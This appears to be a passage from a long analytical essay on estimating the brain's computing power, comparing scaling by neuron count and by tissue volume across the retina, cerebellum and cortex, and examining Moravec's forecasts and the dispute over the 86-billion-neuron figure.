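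This supports Moravec's point about materials. A gram of brain tissue can hold a few large neurons or many small ones, and either way they take up most of it. Glia hardly change the comparison. In the fitted model, the number of glial cells per neuron rises with neuron mass to the power 0.92, so a neuron twice as heavy has about 1.9 times as many, nearly the same as two of the smaller neurons combined. These results come from a model, not direct measurements, but the model fits the cell counts well.

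Cortical mass also increases faster with neuron count in rodents than in primates. In the model, a rodent cortex with ten times as many neurons is about 49 times as heavy, because its neurons are also larger. A primate cortex with ten times as many neurons is only about 12 times as heavy.

The choice of measure can reverse a comparison between two animals. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, lists 306 million cortical neurons for the capybara, a very large rodent, and 442 million for the owl monkey. Mota and Herculano-Houzel put the average mass of these neurons at 124 nanograms in the capybara and 17 in the monkey. (They print the unit as picograms, but the totals only work in nanograms.) These figures imply a cortex of about 48 grams for the capybara and 11 grams for the monkey. Scaling by volume would give the capybara's cortex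 four and a half times as much computing power as the monkey's, while scaling by neurons would give the monkey's 1.4 times as much as the capybara's.

Moravec's claim about energy does worse, at least in comparisons between species. Herculano-Houzel found that the brain's glucose use per neuron varied by only 40% across mice, rats, squirrels, macaques, baboons and humans, and didn't depend on how densely the neurons were packed. A gram of mouse brain has 3 times as many neurons as a gram of human brain and uses 2.9 times as much glucose. Similarly, the review *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* reports that a cubic millimetre of human visual cortex uses about a quarter as much energy as the same volume in a mouse. On these figures, two small neurons use about twice as much energy as one large one.

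Six species is a small sample, and the rule doesn't extend to birds, as von Eugen, Endepols and colleagues (2022) report in *Avian neurons consume three times less glucose than mammalian neurons*. Bird neurons are smaller, and in *Bird neurons use three times less glucose than mammalian neurons* (2022), a news report on the work, von Eugen said that smaller neurons would be expected to use less glucose, but not this much less.

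A bigger problem is that these comparisons are between species, while scaling up from the retina means comparing regions of one brain. The energy figures for different regions support Moravec much better. Herculano-Houzel found that an average neuron in the cortex uses nearly 20 times as much glucose as one in the cerebellum. In Mota and Herculano-Houzel's model, the cortical neuron is also 12 to 41 times as heavy in the same six species, with an average of about 20. Energy use therefore rises roughly in line with size, as Moravec assumed.

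The evidence from regions is more relevant to his estimate, but it comes from only one pair of regions. The cerebellum's average neuron mass is also hard to interpret, because it combines vast numbers of tiny cells with a few very large ones.

### How much of the volume is wiring and glia?

Scaling by volume also assigns computing power to white matter, which consists mainly of long axons and their fatty insulation and may do little computing. Mota and Herculano-Houzel give the human cortex a mass of 1,233 grams, and 44% of that is white matter. That is about 540 grams, more than a third of the weight of the whole brain.

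The retina has long axons too, but most of their length is in the optic nerve, which isn't included in the retina's weight. A comparison by volume therefore includes the brain's long-distance axons but leaves out most of the length of the retina's. Excluding the cortex's white matter from the brain's total would lower the corrected scaling factor from 7,000–9,000 to about 4,500–5,700.

Glia make up about a quarter of the human cortex by mass, a third of the brainstem and other deep structures, and almost two fifths of the cerebellum. They may do some computing. Carlsmith describes a zebrafish experiment in which glia called astrocytes tracked evidence that the fish's actions weren't working, then caused it to change its behaviour. But much of the signalling in glia is slow, and they use far less energy than neurons, so Carlsmith doesn't expect them to add much to the brain's compute.

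Whether glia compute hardly affects the scaling factor. If they make up a similar share of the retina and the brain, leaving them out of both masses barely changes the ratio. Even if the retina had no glia, leaving them out of the brain's mass would lower the factor by only about a quarter. Most of the gap between volume and neuron count comes from the size of the neurons.

### More computing, or just longer reach?

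A neuron can be large because it has more dendrites and synapses, or because its axon is longer. A computer can represent a longer axon as a longer delay before a spike arrives, which takes some memory but almost no extra arithmetic. Extra synapses require more arithmetic because the computer has to process the input to each one.

Some of a neuron's mass clearly serves to carry signals over distance. Mota and Herculano-Houzel estimate that the average human cortical neuron weighs 48 nanograms, with 14 in the white matter and 34 in the grey matter. Most synapses are in the grey matter, but the 34 nanograms include local stretches of axon as well as dendrites. They estimate that the average neuron in an elephant's cortical grey matter weighs 181 nanograms. Scaling by volume implies that the elephant neuron does five times as much computing as the human one.

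Models of single neurons don't settle whether larger neurons need more compute. Carlsmith discusses a simple model by Eugene Izhikevich that takes 13 operations to simulate a millisecond of a neuron's activity, whatever the neuron's size. If that model is good enough, computing when a neuron fires takes as many operations for a large neuron as for a small one. He also discusses a neural network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained in 2020 to imitate a much more detailed neuron model. It needs about 10 million operations per millisecond, more than half of them in its first layer, which processes 1,278 synaptic inputs. With a model like that, a neuron with more inputs would need more operations. Carlsmith leans towards the simpler models, though neuroscientists disagree.

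Energy use gives some indirect evidence. According to Herculano-Houzel, 80% to 90% of the cortex's glucose use supports signalling at synapses that use the chemical glutamate. If a large neuron in a big brain uses no more glucose than a small neuron in a little brain, it probably doesn't do much more signalling, and its extra size mostly lets it reach farther. Within a single brain, however, a cortical neuron uses far more glucose than a cerebellar one, so it probably does far more signalling.

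The comparison between species suggests a *p* near 0 in the formula, and the comparison between cortex and cerebellum suggests one near 1. Moravec's 1989 compromise of one half therefore seems easier to defend than either neuron count or volume alone. It allows for larger neurons doing more, without treating every extra millimetre of axon as more computation.

The choice also matters less than Moravec's numbers suggested. With the retina's corrected weight, the brain has only eight or nine times as much tissue per neuron as the retina, not 100 times. If all the photoreceptors count as neurons, the scaling factor is about 900 at *p* = 0, about 2,700 at *p* = 1/2, and about 8,000 at *p* = 1.

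### What the choice did to the forecast

In 1989 Moravec predicted that a supercomputer would reach 10 trillion instructions per second around 2010 and a personal computer around 2029. That was 10,000 times the power of a Cray 2, then the fastest commercial supercomputer, and about a million times the power of a typical desktop machine. The cost of computing had been falling a thousandfold every 20 years, so the power available for a given price doubled about every two years.

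Switching to volume raised Moravec's target tenfold. He also lowered the assumed price of the machine from $10,000 to $1,000, so the computing he needed per dollar rose a hundredfold overall. His forecast still stayed between about 2020 and 2030 because computing was improving faster. He estimated that the doubling time had fallen to 18 months in the 1980s and 12 months in the late 1990s.

With a steady doubling time, the delay caused by a higher target is easy to work out:

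delay = doubling time × log₂(increase in the target)

A tenfold increase takes 3.3 doublings and a hundredfold increase takes 6.6.

| Doubling time | Delay from a tenfold increase | Delay from a hundredfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 6.6 years | 13.3 years |
| 18 months | 5.0 years | 10.0 years |
| 12 months | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |

Moving from the compromise to volume raised the target tenfold, which delayed Moravec's forecast by three to seven years. Volume gives a target a hundred times higher than neurons alone, a difference of seven to 13 years. Moravec used the same arithmetic in the 1998 commentary, when he told the economist Robin Hanson that a hundredfold gain in computing power was equivalent to about seven years. He also gave Hanson a simple model in which an ordinary computer starts at 100 MIPS, doubles in power every year, and reaches the human level of 100 million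 MIPS in year 20. A target based on neuron count would have been 1 million MIPS, which the same computer would have reached in year 13 or 14.

Most of this delay came from Moravec's figure for the size of the retina. With the corrected weight, scaling by volume gives slightly less than the 10 million MIPS he had started with in 1989, so switching to volume would have made his date a few months earlier.

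The hardware arrived roughly when Moravec expected, as far as FLOP/s and instructions can be compared. At the price of a V100 chip, $1,000 bought about 10¹³ FLOP/s in 2020, which was enough for the 1989 target but only a tenth of the 1998 one. Another tenfold improvement would take until 2023 if FLOP/s per dollar doubled every year, or until about 2027 if it doubled every two years. Both dates fall within the decade he named.

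## What does the cerebellum do to an estimate scaled by neurons?

Moravec and Sandberg both compared the retina with the whole brain, but neurons are far denser in some parts of the brain than in others. The cerebellum has about 80% of the brain's neurons but only a tenth of its mass. Scaling an estimate for the cortex by neurons therefore assigns most of the brain's computing to the cerebellum, while scaling by mass assigns it only a tenth.

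### Where the neurons are

In *Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells make the human brain*, Azevedo, Carvalho and colleagues (2009) counted the neurons in four men's brains. Their counts are still the usual figures for each region. The men were 50, 51, 54 and 71 years old, had died of causes unrelated to the brain and had shown no cognitive impairment.

| Region | Neurons | Share of neurons | Mass | Share of mass | Neurons per gram |
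|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebral cortex, with its white matter | 16.3 billion | 19% | 1,233 g | 82% | 13 million |
| Cerebellum | 69.0 billion | 80% | 154 g | 10% | 448 million |
| Rest of the brain | 0.7 billion | under 1% | 118 g | 8% | 6 million |
| Whole brain | 86.1 billion | 100% | 1,509 g | 100% | 57 million |

The last column is the number of neurons divided by the mass. A gram of cerebellum has about 34 times as many neurons as a gram of cortex. The "rest of the brain" includes the basal ganglia, the thalamus and most of the brainstem. It excludes the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem, because it wasn't cut at the same level in every autopsy.

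Part of the 34-fold difference comes from the cortex's white matter, which is heavy and has few neurons. Castro-Fonseca, Morais and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of age and sex on the absolute cell numbers*, weighed only the grey matter of 43 brains, counted its neurons, and found an average of 21.9 million per gram. The cerebellum still has 20 times as many neurons per gram, even though its 154 grams include white matter.

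### How to count 86 billion cells

The older way to count neurons is to sample thin slices of tissue and scale up by volume. This is difficult for a whole brain because cell density varies widely from place to place. Azevedo and colleagues avoided the problem by breaking up the tissue in detergent and counting the loose nuclei. Mota and Herculano-Houzel's figures come from this method.

Each cell has one nucleus, so the number of nuclei equals the number of cells. The researchers shook the liquid until the nuclei were evenly mixed, stained them with a dye that binds to DNA, and counted those in a small measured volume under a microscope. To find out how many were neurons, they added an antibody that binds to NeuN, a protein found in the nuclei of most neurons but not in glia, and checked at least 500 nuclei from each sample for the antibody.

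For example, if a millilitre of the liquid contains 10 million nuclei and there are 500 millilitres, the tissue had 5 billion cells. If 400 of 500 sampled nuclei carry the antibody, 4 billion of those cells were neurons. A single brain took four to six weeks.

The antibody misses a few types of neuron, including some in the brainstem and the cerebellum's Purkinje cells. Azevedo and colleagues expected these to be too few to matter. They are clearly right about the brain's total, which would rise by only 9% even if every cell outside the cortex and cerebellum were a neuron. But Purkinje cells are large neurons that carry all the signals out of the cerebellum's outer layer, so a count can be accurate to within a few per cent and still leave out cells the region can't work without.

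Researchers disagree about which counting method is better. Walløe, Pakkenberg and Fabricius (2014), in *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*, describe modern slice counting as unbiased, while Castro-Fonseca and colleagues say its results for some structures vary by 100% to 300%. Counts by both methods still put most of the brain's neurons in the cerebellum. Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, lists earlier counts of 70 billion and 101 billion neurons for the cerebellum, both far higher than any modern count for the cortex.

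### Why the cerebellum has so many neurons

Nearly all the cerebellum's neurons are granule cells, which are tiny and densely packed. Dividing each region's mass by its neuron count gives about 75 nanograms of tissue per neuron in the cortex and just over 2 in the cerebellum, including each neuron's share of the glia and blood vessels.

The cerebellum has about 104 million non-neuronal cells per gram, compared with 49 million in the cortex and 66 million in the rest of the brain. Its density of non-neuronal cells is about twice the cortex's, while its density of neurons is 34 times the cortex's. Azevedo and colleagues therefore attribute the cerebellum's low ratio of glia to neurons to its very many, very small neurons, not to a shortage of glia.

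Humans are typical of mammals in this respect. Herculano-Houzel reports that the cortex contains between 13% and 28% of the brain's neurons in 15 of the 18 mammal species counted by 2009. The cortex's share of brain mass varies much more, from 42% in the mouse to 82% in humans, and does not predict its share of neurons. Scaling from cortex to whole brain by mass would multiply a mouse estimate by 2.4 and a human one by 1.2, while scaling by neurons would multiply an estimate by between 3.6 and 7.7 in those 15 species.

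### Scaling up from each region

Suppose a machine can do the job of one whole region of the human brain. The scaling factors for the rest of the calculation follow from the regional counts:

| Starting region | Factor by neurons | Factor by mass | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebral cortex | 5.3 | 1.2 | Neurons, by 4.3 times |
| Cerebellum | 1.25 | 9.8 | Mass, by 7.9 times |
| Rest of the brain | 125 | 13 | Neurons, by about 10 times |

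In the first two rows, scaling by neurons gives a higher whole-brain estimate than scaling by mass when the starting region is the cortex, but a lower one when it is the cerebellum, so neither unit is the cautious choice in general.

The scaling factors are easier to judge as claims about the region that nobody has matched. Starting from the cortex, scaling by neurons implies that the cerebellum needs 4.2 times as much compute as the cortex, while scaling by mass implies that it needs an eighth as much. These figures differ 34-fold, as do the two regions' neuron densities. The whole-brain estimates differ only 4.3-fold because both include the same compute for the cortex.

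Kurzweil's estimate starts from the cerebellum. He assigns 10,000 calculations per second to each cerebellar neuron, which comes to about 7 × 10¹⁴ for the whole cerebellum using the modern neuron count. Scaling this to the whole brain gives 9 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second by neurons and 7 × 10¹⁵ by mass. Nearly all the difference is in the cortex, which gets 1.6 × 10¹⁴ by neurons and 5.5 × 10¹⁵ by mass, although the simulation behind Kurzweil's figure included no cortex.

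The true answer may well lie between the two units. Let *k* be the compute that an average cerebellar neuron needs, divided by what an average cortical neuron needs. Then:

cerebellum's compute = 4.2 × *k* × cortex's compute

Scaling by neurons assumes that *k* is 1, and scaling by mass assumes that it is 1/34. If a granule cell does less computation than a typical cortical neuron, but a gram of cerebellum does more than a gram of cortex, *k* is between the two. With a *k* of 1/10, the cerebellum would need about 40% as much compute as the cortex, and the whole brain would need about 1.5 times as much as the cortex. That factor is much closer to the one for mass than to the one for neurons. If compute follows energy use, *k* would be even smaller, because a cerebellar neuron uses nearly 20 times less energy than a cortical neuron.

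If *k* is again 1/10, an estimate for the cerebellum should be multiplied by about 3.5 to cover the whole brain. Scaling by neurons multiplies it by 1.25, which is too low by roughly a factor of three, and scaling by mass multiplies it by 9.8, which is too high by roughly the same factor. Starting from the cortex is therefore safer, at least when scaling by mass, because the cortex accounts for most of the brain's mass and perhaps most of its computing.

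### The dispute over 86 billion

All these factors depend on counts from four brains, and in 2025 the journal *Brain* published a debate about whether those counts justify the famous total. The debate began with Goriely's article, which appeared online in November 2024. Azevedo and colleagues had published only an average, a standard deviation and a range, but because there were only four brains, Goriely could calculate the individual totals as 78.8, 79.7, 90.3 and 95.4 billion neurons.

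Goriely's confidence interval for the men comes from a standard formula:

margin of error = *t* × standard deviation ÷ √(number of brains)

The standard deviation is 8.1 billion neurons. For four brains, the value of *t* for 95% confidence is 3.18, so the margin of error is about 13 billion neurons either way. The formula assumes that neuron counts follow a bell curve, and four brains are too few to confirm that.

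The second set of brains makes the problem worse. Five women aged 71 to 84 had between 62.1 and 72.1 billion neurons, all fewer than the lowest count among the men. The women's brains were also lighter, averaging 1,291 grams against the men's 1,509. Adjusting in proportion to weight would raise the women's average from 67 to 79 billion and remove most of the gap, but Goriely found no such relationship between weight and neuron number among the women. The lightest brain, at 1,014 grams, had 72 billion neurons, while one of 1,386 grams had 62 billion.

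This is awkward for anyone who scales between individuals as well as regions. The lighter of those two brains had 71 million neurons per gram and the heavier had 45 million. The lighter brain would therefore need 16% more compute than the heavier one if we scaled by neurons, but 27% less if we scaled by mass.

Roberto Lent, who co-led the 2009 study, defended the usual figure in a reply, *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025). He answered criticism of the small sample by pointing to the difficulty of working with human brains after death, but recommended using estimates of neuron numbers cautiously. Christopher von Bartheld, who has written a history of brain cell counting with Herculano-Houzel, sent the journal a separate reply. According to Darwinian Conservatism's *86 Billion Neurons in the Human Brain Explain Our Human Nature* (2026), he conceded that it would be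 absurd to say every human brain has exactly 86 billion neurons, since people vary, but thought rough estimates were still worth having.

People surely vary, but neither sex nor age is an obvious explanation for the gap between the two studies. Castro-Fonseca and colleagues found almost the same average number of cortical neurons in men and women, 10.3 and 10.0 billion, and no decline between the ages of 25 and 87, though they had only 11 women and didn't count the cerebellum. The gap may be mostly in the cerebellum. By their summary, the 2009 study found 12.4 billion neurons in men's cortical grey matter, and the later of the two found 11.8 billion in women's. The whole-brain averages differ by 19 billion, so most of the difference must be outside the cortical grey matter, and the cerebellum is the only other region with enough neurons to account for it.

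For scaling, the total matters less than the ratio between regions. Counting only the cortex's grey matter, the neuron factor from cortex to whole brain is 7.0 for the men and 5.7 for the women, a difference of about a fifth. (The factor of 5.3 used above is lower because it includes neurons from the samples of white matter.)

Combining the most extreme modern counts from different laboratories gives a much wider range. The factor is 3.7 with 26 billion neurons in the cortex and 69 billion in the cerebellum, and 11 with 10.2 billion and 101 billion. No study has found either combination in a single group of brains, and the count of 10.2 billion leaves out a small part of the temporal lobe. Even so, the lowest of these factors is three times the factor by mass. Better counts could therefore narrow the range of estimates by neurons, but they couldn't make them match the estimate by mass.

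The disagreement over neuron counts hardly matters when an estimate is scaled up from the cerebellum. The cerebellum contains most of the brain's neurons, so the same extreme counts give neuron factors of 1.1 to 1.4.

### What changes if the cerebellum is left out

Instead of choosing a unit for the cerebellum, some people would leave it out. The effect on an estimate that starts from the cortex depends on what they would otherwise have assumed:

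| Treatment of the cerebellum | Its compute, relative to the cortex | Whole brain, relative to the cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0 | 1.0 to 1.1 |
| Scaled by mass | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| Assumed equal to the cortex | 1 | 2.0 to 2.1 |
| Scaled by neurons | 4.2 | 5.3 |

The small ranges come from scaling the rest of the brain by neurons or by mass. Leaving out the cerebellum lowers the estimate by only a tenth if you scale by mass, but by a factor of five if you scale by neurons.

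*Correcting a misconception*, a forum post by a medical student, argues for leaving the cerebellum out when thinking about consciousness. The student suggests that its neurons do little more than filter the noisy signals the rest of the brain sends to the limbs. The student says the cerebellum has about 60 billion neurons and concludes that removing them wouldn't change the order of magnitude of the brain's neuron count. By the 2009 counts, though, removing the cerebellum cuts the total from 86 billion to 17 billion. That fivefold drop is more than half an order of magnitude, and larger than any of the disagreements in *Brain*.

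For estimates that start from the retina, leaving out the cerebellum widens the gap between scaling by neurons and scaling by mass. The retina has 500 to 600 million neurons per gram, counting all its photoreceptors, which is closer to the density of the cerebellum than to that of any other large part of the brain. Without the cerebellum, the scaling factor by neurons falls from about 780 to 155, while the factor by mass falls only from about 7,000–8,000 to 6,000–7,500. The two then differ by a factor of 40 or more, instead of about ten. Scaled by neurons without the cerebellum, Moravec's figure for the retina would give the brain only 1.5 × 10¹¹ calculations per second, lower than any estimate in Carlsmith's table.

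Elephants are a good reason to distrust estimates scaled by total neuron count. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human number, so scaling by neurons implies that it needs three times the compute of a human brain. But 251 billion of those neurons were in the cerebellum. Without the cerebellum, the elephant has about 6 billion neurons and the human about 17 billion, so the human brain would get the larger estimate. The paper suggests that the elephant's huge cerebellum might be related to its specialised senses and movements. If so, the extra neurons may do a great deal of computing that has little to do with the abilities people usually have in mind when they compare a machine to a brain.

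### Life without a cerebellum

Very few people are born without a cerebellum. In 2015, doctors in China described one in *Brain*, a 24-year-old woman who went to hospital with dizziness. She was married and had a daughter. She hadn't walked unaided until she was seven, and other people couldn't understand her speech until she was six. As an adult she walked unsteadily and slurred her words, but she understood language and could express herself. Her doctors described her intellectual impairment as mild.

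Her case shows that a brain can support conversation and family life without a cerebellum, which normally holds four fifths of the brain's neurons. It is much weaker evidence about what those neurons do in other people, because her brain developed without a cerebellum from the start, and other regions may have taken over work that the cerebellum usually does. She also had difficulties beyond walking, and nobody can know how she would have done on demanding intellectual tasks with a cerebellum.

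People whose cerebellum is damaged later in life provide a different kind of evidence, because their brains had been relying on it. In 1998 the neurologist Jeremy Schmahmann and the neuropsychologist Janet Sherman described 20 patients with disease confined to the cerebellum. Many had trouble with planning, abstract reasoning, fluent speech and spatial tasks, and some had blunted emotions or behaved inappropriately. These problems were generally milder than those caused by serious damage to the cortex, but they wouldn't be expected if the cerebellum only filtered signals to the limbs.

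Comparisons between species also suggest that the cortex and the cerebellum work together. Herculano-Houzel found that mammals with more neurons in the cortex have correspondingly more in the cerebellum. This removes an earlier group's argument that the two regions evolved separately, which was based on the cortex taking up a growing share of volume in larger brains while the cerebellum's share stays about the same. A region's share of the brain's volume is a poor guide to its share of neurons. The pattern is indirect evidence about cognition, because animals might need more neurons in both regions just to control more complicated movements. The elephant also doesn't fit the pattern.

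Theories that place creative thought in the cortex usually still give the cerebellum some role beyond movement. In *The evolution of human-type consciousness*, Ben Zvi (2025) compares the cerebellum to a factory's production line and the cortex to its research department. In this account, signals pass through the cerebellum mostly in one direction, which suits fast, precisely timed control, while looping activity in the cortex produces new ideas. Ben Zvi presents this as a preliminary hypothesis and still gives the cerebellum some cognitive and emotional functions.

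### Which tasks should the computer match?

Carlsmith's figure of 100 billion neurons includes the cerebellum. This suits his question, which is how much compute is enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, including playing the violin and catching a ball. Including the cerebellum is the safer choice here because leaving it out could make the estimate too low, whereas including neurons that turn out not to matter would only make it higher than necessary.

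*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* treats the cerebellum as largely irrelevant to having a mind, which is understandable given the criteria it uses: stable goals, a consistent personality, an ability to act in an environment, a capacity to learn, and general intelligence. A system doesn't need to meet all five, the environment can be entirely digital, and none of the criteria requires a body. There is therefore little reason for an estimate of how many such minds a data centre could run to include 69 billion neurons that mostly help coordinate movement.

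The two positions are compatible because they apply to different machines. A humanoid robot has to move dozens of joints at once, so an estimate that left out the cerebellum would omit the part of the brain most obviously suited to the job. A computer that only reads and writes has no muscles to coordinate. The patients with cerebellar damage are a reason to include some compute for the cerebellum's role in planning and language, but no evidence suggests that this role needs four times as much compute as the whole cortex.

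The woman in China eventually walked and talked, but years later than other children. If the cerebellum mainly makes learning faster, an adult could still use skills they had already learned without it, but a child would struggle to learn them. A computer meant to match an adult's existing skills might then need no equivalent of the cerebellum, but one meant to learn those skills as quickly as a child does would need one.

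## How much does neuron density vary across the cortex?

The cortex averages 13 million neurons per gram, but density varies widely between areas, so an estimate that starts from one area, such as V1, depends on that area's density. Human V1 has more than three times as many neurons per gram as the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead that helps with planning and decisions. Many prefrontal neurons also receive far more inputs than V1 neurons.

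### The uniform column

In 1980 Rockel, Hiorns and Powell reported that a narrow column of cortex, from the surface to the white matter, has about the same number of neurons almost everywhere. *The large numbers of minicolumns in the primary visual cortex* gives the figure as 80 to 120 neurons in a cylinder 30 micrometres wide, across several areas and species. The main exception was the primary visual cortex (V1) in primates, with 270.

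If this finding were right, surface area would work as well as neuron count for scaling from one patch of cortex to the rest. A patch with 1% of the surface would have about 1% of the neurons, and only V1 would need a correction. The finding also led to the idea that the cortex repeats one standard circuit, which would make it more plausible that every column needs the same compute.

A column's neuron count depends on both density and thickness:

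neurons per mm² of surface = neurons per mm³ × thickness in mm

Density could therefore vary without contradicting the claim, as long as denser areas were proportionally thinner. They are thinner, but not by enough. Collins and colleagues peeled off the cortex of several primates, flattened it, cut it into pieces and counted the nuclei in each piece. Cahalane, Charvet and Finlay (2012), in *Systematic, balancing gradients in neuron density and number across the primate isocortex*, reanalysed these counts and found that neuron density rises from the front of the cortex to the back. Density and neurons per column both vary about fivefold, but thickness varies only about twofold. Cahalane and colleagues suggest that nobody had remarked on the gradient because thickness changes only modestly.

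They also examined slices from four species of South and Central American monkey. Neuron density rose towards the back in all four, though the trend in the tufted capuchin was weak enough to be due to chance. In the baboon, areas that receive signals from the senses were 1.26 times as dense as its front-to-back trend alone would predict.

Neuron density can differ by a factor of two to four between individual areas. In an owl monkey, *Cell and neuron densities in the primary motor cortex of primates* reports 97 million neurons per gram in V1 and 41 million in the primary motor cortex. Carlsmith quotes 2016 figures from Collins and colleagues for a chimpanzee, in which neuron density in V1 was 1.2 times that in V2, the next visual area, and up to 3.5 times that in the other areas compared.

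### Human association areas

Association areas combine information from several sources and aren't devoted to one sense or to movement. They include much of the prefrontal, temporal and parietal cortex. Ribeiro, Ventura-Antunes and colleagues (2013), in *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many*, measured neuron density in these areas in the right hemisphere of a 65-year-old woman. They cut the hemisphere into 101 slices from front to back, separated the grey matter from the white with a scalpel, and counted the neurons in each slice.

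| Region | Neurons per gram of grey matter | Share of cortical neurons | Share of grey-matter volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefrontal | 17.7 million | 7.6% | 10.0% |
| Upper cortex behind the prefrontal | 18.8 million | 27.1% | 32.9% |
| Temporal | 18.0 million | 11.8% | 14.0% |
| Insula | 19.9 million | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Parietal | 25.4 million | 19.1% | 18.7% |
| Occipital, including V1 | 39.0 million | 33.3% | 22.9% |
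| V1 alone | 58.2 million | not given | not given |

V1 has 3.3 times the neuron density of the prefrontal cortex, but the prefrontal cortex has about the same density as most other regions. Outside the occipital region, a region's share of volume is therefore a fairly good guide to its share of neurons. It is less accurate to assume a uniform column, with the same number of neurons under every square millimetre of cortex. That number rises from about 20,000 at the front of the brain to more than 90,000 in V1, and it rises from front to back even when the occipital region is excluded.

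The data come from one hemisphere of one person, and Ribeiro and colleagues lost some tissue when slicing it. They counted 4.6 billion neurons, compared with an average of 6.2 billion in hemispheres they had studied before. The shares should still be about right if every slice lost a similar proportion. The researchers also chose the front edge of the "occipital" region after seeing the data, placing it at the slice where the relationship between volume and neurons changed. That makes the division between the two zones look cleaner than it would with a boundary chosen in advance.

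The prefrontal share also depends on where the boundary is drawn. Ribeiro and colleagues counted as prefrontal only the cortex in front of the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two hemispheres. This is 10% of the grey matter, while the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann's classic figure for the human prefrontal cortex was 29% of the cortex. *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons* (2016) puts the prefrontal share at about 8% of cortical neurons in both humans and other primates, similar to the 7.6% in the table.

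### Does an area's size predict its neuron count?

Mice allow a finer test because anatomists have mapped their cortical areas in detail. In *Distribution of neurons in functional areas of the mouse cerebral cortex*, Herculano-Houzel, Watson and Paxinos (2013) divided the cortex of four mice into 18 areas and counted the neurons in each. Neuron density varied 3.2-fold between areas, and the number of neurons per square millimetre of cortical surface varied 4.5-fold.

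Volume nevertheless predicted neuron number well. A straight line relating the two accounted for 90% of the variation between areas. The visual areas were the exception, with far more neurons than their volume would suggest. Surface area was a poor guide, as five of the areas show:

| Mouse area | Share of surface | Share of volume | Share of neurons | Factor by surface | Factor by volume | Factor by neurons |
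|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 6.3% | 5.5% | 9.4% | 16 | 18 | 11 |
| Motor | 9.1% | 12.2% | 10.1% | 11 | 8 | 10 |
| Touch, face | 9.6% | 13.9% | 13.4% | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Retrosplenial | 9.4% | 5.8% | 6.2% | 11 | 17 | 16 |
| Cingulate | 4.7% | 3.6% | 3.1% | 21 | 27 | 32 |

Each factor in the table scales an estimate for one area up to the whole cortex. The motor, face and retrosplenial areas have almost the same surface area, but the face area has more than twice as many neurons as the retrosplenial area because its cortex is more than twice as thick. Volume accounts for thickness, so the volume factors are within about 25% of the neuron factors for every area except V1. For V1, scaling by volume gives an estimate 1.7 times as high as scaling by neurons.

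Herculano-Houzel and colleagues took the volumes from a standard atlas instead of measuring them in the same mice, and they had to multiply the counts by 1.3 to 1.5 to make up for tissue lost in cutting. Neither weakness is likely to explain why V1 stands out, since the human hemisphere shows the same pattern.

V1's unusual neuron density complicates the functional method, because vision is the cortical function that machines have imitated for longest and the one for which researchers have compared machines with real neurons in the most detail. An estimate based on the face area of mouse cortex would be nearly the same whether it was scaled by neurons or volume.

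### Neurons with different numbers of inputs

Even an accurate neuron count can give a wrong compute estimate if neurons in one area do more than neurons in another. The main evidence for such a difference comes from pyramidal cells, a type of neuron common throughout the cortex. Their dendrites carry small knobs called spines, each of which receives at least one excitatory input (an input that makes the cell more likely to fire). The number of spines can therefore be used to estimate how many excitatory inputs a cell has.

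Guy Elston and colleagues injected dye into single cells in slices cut parallel to the surface of the cortex. Standard slices run at right angles to the surface and cut off many dendrites, which can make cells from different areas look more alike than they are. According to *Parallel Development of Chromatin Patterns, Neuron Morphology, and Connections*, the group examined about 2,000 cells from 27 areas in more than 15 macaques. All the cells came from layer III, one of the cortex's six layers.

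*Pyramidal cell development* (Elston and Fujita, 2014) reports a 23-fold difference in spine number between V1 and the prefrontal cortex of adult primates. Its macaque figures suggest a smaller gap. A prefrontal cell grows about 15,900 spines on average and later loses about 7,400, leaving roughly 8,500, which is 9 to 14 times the 600 to 900 on an adult V1 cell. Much of the difference develops after birth. At three and a half months, the most densely covered stretches of dendrite have about 30 spines per 10 micrometres in every area studied. By adulthood, this has fallen to about 6 in V1 but only to 25 in the prefrontal cortex.

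Chimpanzees seem to follow the same pattern, since *Dendritic morphology of pyramidal neurons in the chimpanzee neocortex* found more complex dendrites in the prefrontal cortex than in the touch, motor and visual areas it sampled. Mice don't follow it, since Elston and Fujita give only a twofold difference in spine number across the mouse cortex, and *The meso-connectomes of mouse, marmoset, and macaque* reports no detectable gradient in spine density along mouse dendrites. The mouse counts are therefore good evidence about where neurons are, but they are misleading about how similar primate neurons are to one another.

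Even if compute rises with the number of inputs, the ratio of 23 is probably too high for average neurons. It covers only the basal dendrites, which spread out from the base of the cell, of one cell type in one layer. Cahalane and colleagues cite evidence that the number of synapses per cubic millimetre is about the same in visual, auditory and prefrontal cortex. If so, an average prefrontal neuron has only about 3.3 times as many synapses as an average V1 neuron, because prefrontal cortex has 3.3 times as much tissue per neuron.

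Neurons in different regions differ in how readily they fire as well as in their inputs. Elston and Fujita describe recordings in which V1 cells fired faster than prefrontal cells when both received the same electric current. A method that budgets compute for each spike could therefore raise the estimate for V1 relative to prefrontal cortex, offsetting some of the difference in inputs.

The effect on a whole-cortex estimate depends on how many neurons need the extra compute. The prefrontal cortex has 7.6% of the cortex's neurons. If each of them needed 23 times as much compute as a V1 neuron, and all other neurons needed the same as a V1 neuron, the total would be 2.7 times the figure from scaling V1 by neurons. With a ratio of 3.3 instead of 23, the total would be only 17% above that figure. It could be much higher if the temporal and parietal areas also need extra compute. If every neuron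 outside the occipital region needed 23 times as much as a V1 neuron, the total would be 16 times as high, but that case is extreme because prefrontal cells are among the spiniest in the cortex.

Scaling by volume makes part of this correction automatically, because it assigns a prefrontal neuron 3.3 times the compute of a V1 neuron. That ratio is right if compute is proportional to synapse count and synapse density is uniform. So within the cortex, volume looks like a better basis for scaling than neuron count.

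### How many neurons are in V1?

Carlsmith puts the number of neurons in human V1 between 300 million and 3 billion. The low figure comes from a 1995 estimate of 140 million in each hemisphere. The high figure is an extrapolation from chimpanzees.

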